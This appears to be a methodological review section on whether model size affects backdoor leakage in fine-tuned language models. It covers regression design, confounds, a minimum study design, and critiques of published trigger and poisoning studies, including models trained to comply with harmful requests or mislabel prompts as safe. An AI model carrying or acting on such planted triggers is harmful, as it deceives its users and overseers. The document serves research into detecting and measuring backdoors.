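1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ · ln[(1 + 0.67) / (1 − 0.67)] = 0.81.
2. Calculate the standard error: 1 / √(13 − 3) = 0.32.
3. Take 1.96 standard errors on each side, giving 0.19 to 1.43.
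4. Transform back, giving correlations from 0.19 to 0.89.

Even taken at face value, the result is compatible with a weak relationship or a very strong one. The interval is also calculated as if the 13 models were independent, but most of them are related to another model in the sample. If they carried as much information as seven independent models, the interval would run from −0.17 to 0.95. The interval also doesn't account for the doubts about the models' sizes or the heavy influence of the few models above 200 billion parameters.

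### A regression with family effects

A regression can take family into account. For seed s of model m in family f, let

L(m, s) = α(f) + β · log₁₀ N(m) + u(m) + e(m, s)

L is leakage, N is the number of parameters, and α is each family's intercept. The slope β is the change in leakage for a tenfold increase in size. The term u is a model's deviation from its family's trend, and e is the noise in a single run. The regression should treat all the answers from a run as one result, or it will understate the uncertainty.

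Schreiber and Goldstein's published effects show how much model family can matter, though they measure emergent misalignment, not leakage. Fitting this regression to each model's average over seeds, but with one starting level for all families, gives a slope of 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size (95% interval 0.6 to 2.1). With a separate starting level for each family, the slope falls to 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.7), and the interval includes zero.

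The slope falls because including family effects limits the regression to comparisons within families. The three models with the largest effects then can't contribute to the slope, because the two DeepSeek models are the same size and GPT-4o is the only member of its family in the sample. Run noise accounts for about 30% of the variance that this regression leaves unexplained, so even unlimited seeds would narrow the interval by only about a sixth.

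Another check is to drop one family at a time and refit the regression without family effects. Here GPT-4o counts as its own family.

| Family left out | Slope per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.3 |
| Llama | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 1.6 |

The slope stays positive whichever model family is left out, so no single developer creates the trend, but leaving out DeepSeek shrinks the slope by almost a third. This check can't detect a confound that all the families share. For example, if every developer gave its largest models more elaborate post-training, the slope would still be positive after leaving out any one family.

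#### When each family has its own range of sizes

Suppose one developer supplies the small models in a sample and another supplies the large ones. Including family effects in the analysis can't separate the effect of model size from differences between the developers, because either could explain the same results.

| Family | Size | Leakage | Predicted from size alone | Predicted from family alone |
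|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1B | 4% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| A | 2B | 5% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| B | 10B | 9% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| B | 20B | 8% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| C | 100B | 12% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| C | 200B | 13% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Leakage rises 4 points for every tenfold increase in model size under the size explanation, while size has no effect under the family explanation. Both explanations fit every result to within about a point. The correlation between leakage and log size is 0.98, which would look like overwhelming evidence in a plot.

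With family effects included, the regression estimates the slope from only three twofold differences in size within families. If each result has a standard error of 1 point, the estimated slope is 1.1 points per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 6.4, which is consistent with both explanations. If every family had just one model, the regression could not estimate the slope. The remedy is to choose families whose sizes overlap, such as a 1B and a 100B model from each.

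#### Interactions and long lists of controls

The regression above assumes that size has the same effect at every rank and learning rate. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, however, the 32B model was clearly more misaligned than the smaller ones at rank 1 but not at rank 64. A regression with separate terms for size and rank would give an average gap of about 4 points at all four ranks, hiding this difference. Adding an interaction term, the product of log size and log rank, lets the effect of size change with rank. An interaction between log size and log learning rate does the same for learning rate.

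Estimating an interaction between model size and rank takes more seeds than estimating the average effect of size. With two sizes, two ranks and S seeds in each combination, the size gap averaged over ranks has a variance of σ²/S, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The difference between the gaps at the two ranks has a variance of 4σ²/S, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many seeds.

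With only a dozen or so models, it is better to hold most of the differences between them fixed when choosing models than to adjust for them all in a regression. In Schreiber and Goldstein's sample, the regression with family effects already estimates six numbers from 13 models. Adding six more variables, such as active parameters, pretraining tokens, post-training, architecture, learning rate and starting alignment, would leave one degree of freedom, and the 95% interval would extend 12.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 2.4. The standard error would probably grow as well, because several of these variables rise with size. It is also better to settle on one regression in advance, because including or omitting each of the six variables allows 64 different regressions, some of which may give the result a researcher hopes for.

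### A minimum design

A study that aims to say something about size in general, for one behavior, needs at least the following:

| Part of the design | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Families | Three, covering overlapping ranges of size |
| Sizes | Three per family, at least tenfold from smallest to largest |
| Ranks | Two, one low and one high |
| Seeds | Four for each combination of model and rank |
| Versions per seed | Triggered fine-tunes at two doses, plus a control |

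This comes to 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 216 runs. One control can serve both doses if every version has the same number of examples and update steps. Choosing the learning rate from five candidates for each model and rank adds 90 control runs, which should use different seeds from the main experiment.

The four seeds can also cover four triggers, one per seed, with the same four in every model. This design can't separate seed noise from the effect of the trigger, but a claim about model size has to hold across both seeds and triggers.

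Even this design can detect only large effects. Suppose that, at a given rank and dose, leakage has a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, and models deviate from their family's trend by 3 points. With model sizes evenly spaced over a tenfold range, the 95% interval for the slope would be about ±8 points per tenfold increase in size. Increasing the number of seeds from four to ten would narrow the interval only to ±7, while increasing the number of families from three to six would narrow it to ±5.

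A researcher who can't do all 216 runs could drop one dose, which leaves 144, and limit the claim to the remaining dose. Cutting the design to one family would remove more runs, but the result would apply only to that family.

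## What published comparisons held fixed

Published comparisons fall well short of this minimum design. Most had other aims, such as finding hidden triggers, and only happen to report behavior without the trigger at several sizes. Their results can still look like a size trend, so it matters what each one held fixed.

### Six models from 1B to 70B

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes. The researchers trained about 800 models with triggers to test methods of finding a trigger. They started from six models in four families: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B (from the Allen Institute for AI), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. The triggered behaviors included complying with harmful requests and labeling harmful prompts as safe. For both of these, the training data also contained harmful prompts without the trigger, paired with a refusal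 or the correct label.

| Behavior | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, no trigger | 11% | 13% | 1% | 23% | 45% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance, trigger | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Wrong "safe" label, no trigger | 13% | 1% | 14% | 1% | 0% | 8% |
| Wrong "safe" label, trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |

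In every model, the other two behaviors, a very negative tone and hostility toward one named person, appeared at most 3% of the time without the trigger.

Harmful compliance without the trigger has no overall relationship with model size (rank correlation −0.03), but the correlation is 0.70 without the 70B model, whose rate was zero. Because of memory limits, that model is the only one Hughes and colleagues trained exclusively with LoRA. The others received either LoRA or full fine-tuning. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model, the choice between these methods changed emergent misalignment about tenfold, so the zero at 70B could come from the training method, Meta's safety training or size.

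The ranking also depends on the behavior. Gemma 12B had the highest rate of harmful compliance without the trigger and the lowest rate of wrong labels. Comparing only the three Llamas doesn't remove this dependence, since the 8B model had the highest rate on one behavior and the lowest on the other. The Llamas also come from three different releases, and the 1B model was trained partly by distillation.

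The published table leaves out the controls, so none of these rates is an estimate of leakage. Hughes and colleagues trained a control for every configuration, on the same data without the triggered examples. They write that rates without the trigger generally stay close to those of a clean model, but describe the 8B and 12B models as partly leaking on harmful compliance. If Gemma's control complied with 40% of harmful requests, Gemma's leakage would be only 5 points. Comparing each model with its matched control could give an estimate of leakage without further training.

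Each column also shows whichever version of the model had the strongest trigger for that behavior. These versions can differ in trigger, share of triggered examples (1% to 10%), number of epochs (one to six) and training method. Choosing them by trigger strength also favors runs that learned the behavior unusually well, which may leak more as a result. The 8B Llama's raw leakage rate is twice the 1B Llama's, but as a share of each model's rate with the trigger, the two are similar (28% and 29%).

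#### Words that were never triggers

In a post about the same work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that most models show no leakage of harmful compliance. The post averages over two triggers, while the preprint's table uses the strongest version, which may be why the post sounds more reassuring.

Both also report that many words other than the trigger set off the behavior. For the preprint, Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts. In a Llama 8B model trained to comply with harmful requests, the median token produced compliance 53% of the time, compared with 97% for the trigger. In a Qwen 4B model trained to mislabel prompts, 97% of the random tokens changed the label.

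The Qwen result contrasts with the table's rate of only 1% for the same behavior when nothing is added to the prompt, though the two figures may come from different versions of the model. A model that seems free of leakage on plain prompts may still respond to almost any added word, and a size comparison that used only plain prompts would miss this. A comparison that added random words would need to test the control on the same words, since some of them may weaken refusals in any model.

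#### Settings that broke the 8B model

A side experiment shows how shared settings can distort a size comparison. Hughes and colleagues added a penalty during full fine-tuning to keep each model close to its original behavior on prompts without the trigger. The settings that had worked for smaller models failed on Llama 8B. Its score on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, fell from about 78% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and it showed the triggered behavior at most about 1% of the time.

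A broken model like this would probably look free of leakage. Reporting trigger strength and general ability alongside leakage makes such cases easy to spot.

Hughes and colleagues found no particular pattern in how well models learn a trigger across behaviors, trigger types and model sizes. Their data support that conclusion for these six models, but can't show how size affects leakage.

### A steady decline across three families

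In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the false activation rate with a one-word trigger falls from 1.2% at 7B to 1.0% at 12B and 0.8% at 20B, which looks much more like a size effect.

All three models had full fine-tuning on 2,500 examples per trigger, mixed with matched examples without the trigger, and the results are averages over three seeds. Different baseline rates probably don't explain the differences in leakage, because the trained behavior is too specific for a model without fine-tuning to produce by accident.

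But each model size comes from a different family (Qwen, Mistral and gpt-oss), so the data can't separate the effect of size from that of developer. If the three rates were unrelated to size, they would still fall with each increase in size one time in six.

The decline also depends on whether size means total or active parameters. The gpt-oss model is a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters, the fewest of the three. Ordering the models by active parameters, from smallest to largest, would give rates of 0.8%, 1.2% and 1.0%, which is not a steady decline.

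Trigger strength rises with total size. Averaged over the three subject areas tested, it was 94.5% for Qwen, 95.3% for Mistral and 96.4% for gpt-oss. The models that responded most reliably to the trigger therefore activated least often without it. This is evidence against the explanation that models with more false activations had learned more of the behavior. It fits the idea that some models recognize the trigger more precisely, but this could come from differences in pretraining or post-training as easily as from size.

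The gap nearly disappears with longer triggers, but the rates are then so low that a floor effect could hide a remaining difference. The test queries were general requests, so they don't measure how each model responds to a question on the trigger's subject that lacks the trigger word. Such questions would be a harder test, and the models might rank differently on them.

### A suite that had to leak little

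*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* has the best-matched pair of sizes, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. Both models have 28 layers, with adapters in the same layers of each. Both trained for 3,939 steps on the same 500 triggered examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, with the same learning rate and the same five seeds.

The adapter's rank rose with model width, from 42 in the 1.5B model to 100 in the 7B model, so the adapter had about 5.5% as many parameters as a square weight matrix in both. Because the 7B model had both a higher rank and a greater width, Chen and colleagues' rule for ordinary LoRA would set its learning rate at about 0.42 times the 1.5B model's. Both models used the same rate, which may have been too high for the 7B model. The Qwen models had no control fine-tunes, but this matters little because the trained output was a hostile phrase repeated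 ten times.

The paper's main method is a sparse form of LoRA in which only a few of the adapter's directions are active for each token. With these adapters, models of the two sizes leaked equally often, each producing the trained output 4 times in 15,000 tests without the trigger.

The suite can't show that size has no effect on leakage, because it was designed to leak very little. Each model had to give the trained output on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of prompts without it, so the models' leakage rates can't differ by more than half a percentage point.

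This kind of selection can hide even a large effect. Suppose a typical run of a large model leaks 2% and a typical run of a small one leaks 0.2%. If researchers keep only the runs that leak less than 0.5%, the remaining large-model runs are atypical, and the two sizes look alike.

In this suite, the limit probably didn't exclude individual runs, since the paper reports seeds 42 to 46 for every configuration. But researchers can also select a recipe because it produces little leakage. This recipe used 20 ordinary examples for every triggered one, which gave the models plenty of practice at withholding the phrase. Every ordinary example began with a tag marking it as clean, and so did the test prompts. The models therefore had to distinguish one familiar tag from another, which may be easier than handling a prompt with no tag, a case the paper doesn't test.

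#### Four activations are very few

If all the tests were independent, the 7B model's rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to five times the 1.5B model's. The true uncertainty is greater, because the same prompts triggered the phrase repeatedly. Every appearance of the phrase in the suite came from one of 20 prompts, and six of those triggered it in more than one model. One prompt, which asked how a sentence made the model feel, triggered it in all five seeds of the 1.5B model with ordinary LoRA in a single layer. Replacing a handful of prompts could change the comparison.

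Pooling the two kinds of adapter would also create a false size effect. In a single layer, the 1.5B model gave the trained output 20 times in 5,000 tests with ordinary LoRA, but only 3 times with the sparse version. The experimenters lacked the compute to train ordinary LoRA adapters at 7B. If both kinds were counted, the 1.5B model would have 27 activations in 30,000 tests and the 7B model 4 in 15,000. The smaller model would appear to leak at more than three times the rate, purely because only it had the leakier kind of adapter.

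### Other sizes within one family

Lelle's Qwen 2.5 models, at 1.5B and 7B, are the only pair here with results at several doses. Plain prompts produced little leakage to compare. In single-seed runs with 3 to 50 triggered examples, the 1.5B classifier's leakage ranged from −5 to +1.7 points, at most three of 60 test prompts in either direction. The evidence of a difference between sizes comes from near-trigger prompts, where it depends on the dose.

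Kwon and colleagues also trained a well-matched pair, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, with the same rank, learning rate and number of epochs. They report a misalignment rate of 1.2% with no system prompt for the 7B models, or about 24 of 2,000 answers. They show results for the 14B models in scatter plots but give no matching figure, because they aimed to predict which prompts bring the misalignment back. Publishing that figure, along with control fine-tunes at both sizes, would allow a direct comparison of leakage.

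A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that report rates without the trigger for three or more model sizes from one family, all trained the same way.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, using input length as the trigger. For each size, it reports trigger strength and the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. That loss could come from leakage, since a model that gives the trained answer to an ordinary input is usually wrong, or from fine-tuning that made the model worse in general. Counting how many of the wrong answers were the trained answer, and comparing that count with a control, would distinguish the two causes.

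*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but plants the trigger in pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Its comparison across sizes uses one seed per model and trains the models on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, so the amount of clean data increases with model size. At two low poisoning rates, the behavior appeared at most 1.4% of the time with the trigger and never without it, so these models had learned almost nothing that could leak.

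### The checks side by side

The table covers the five fine-tuning studies discussed above. "Not stated" means that the paper doesn't give the setting.

| Study | Sizes | Families | Rank | Learning rate | Dose | Baseline or control | Seeds | Quantity measured | Strongest conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 1B, 4B, 7B, 8B, 12B, 70B | Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Gemma | Not stated; some full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 1% to 10% of examples, 1 to 6 epochs | Controls trained, but their rates are not in the table by size | Not stated | Behavior with and without the trigger | Rates without the trigger vary widely by model and behavior |
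| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | 7B, 12B, 20B | Qwen, Mistral, gpt-oss | None (full fine-tuning) | Configuration in an appendix | 2,500 examples per trigger | No control rates in the table | 3 | False activations on general queries | All three models rarely activate, and longer triggers reduce the rate |
| *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* | 1.5B, 2B, 7B | Qwen (1.5B, 7B), Gemma (2B) | 42, 64, 100 | 0.0002 | 500 triggered examples, 3 epochs | Controls for Gemma only | 5 | Trained phrase on prompts with a clean tag | This recipe can keep leakage below 0.5% at each size |
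| Lelle | 1.5B, 7B | Qwen | 16 | 0.0002 | 3 to 50 triggered examples, 200 steps | Control at both sizes | 1 to 3 for most doses | Near-trigger response | The 7B model learns the trigger from fewer examples; the two respond alike at 25 and 50 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 7B, 14B | Qwen | 32 | 0.00001 | 1 epoch on each of five data sets | Untouched 7B model | Not stated | Misaligned answers under 18 system prompts | Hidden-state similarity predicts the response at both sizes; no conclusion about size |

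The studies most often held fixed the learning rate and the dose (the amount of triggered training). At least four of the five used a single learning rate for every model size, and four used the same dose for every size. These are also the easiest controls to apply, because they only require running the same script on another model.

Three studies compare at least two sizes from one family under one recipe, and three use several seeds for at least some results. Only Lelle reports a control fine-tune at every size, and only Lelle reports results at several doses for each size. Schreiber and Goldstein's work on emergent misalignment also has a control for every open model, so running controls is feasible even with a dozen models.

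Rank is among the least controlled settings. None of the five studies reports results for more than one rank at two sizes of the same model family, even though the choice of rank determined whether the largest model stood out in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments without a trigger. None of the studies reports leakage at several learning rates for each size, either.
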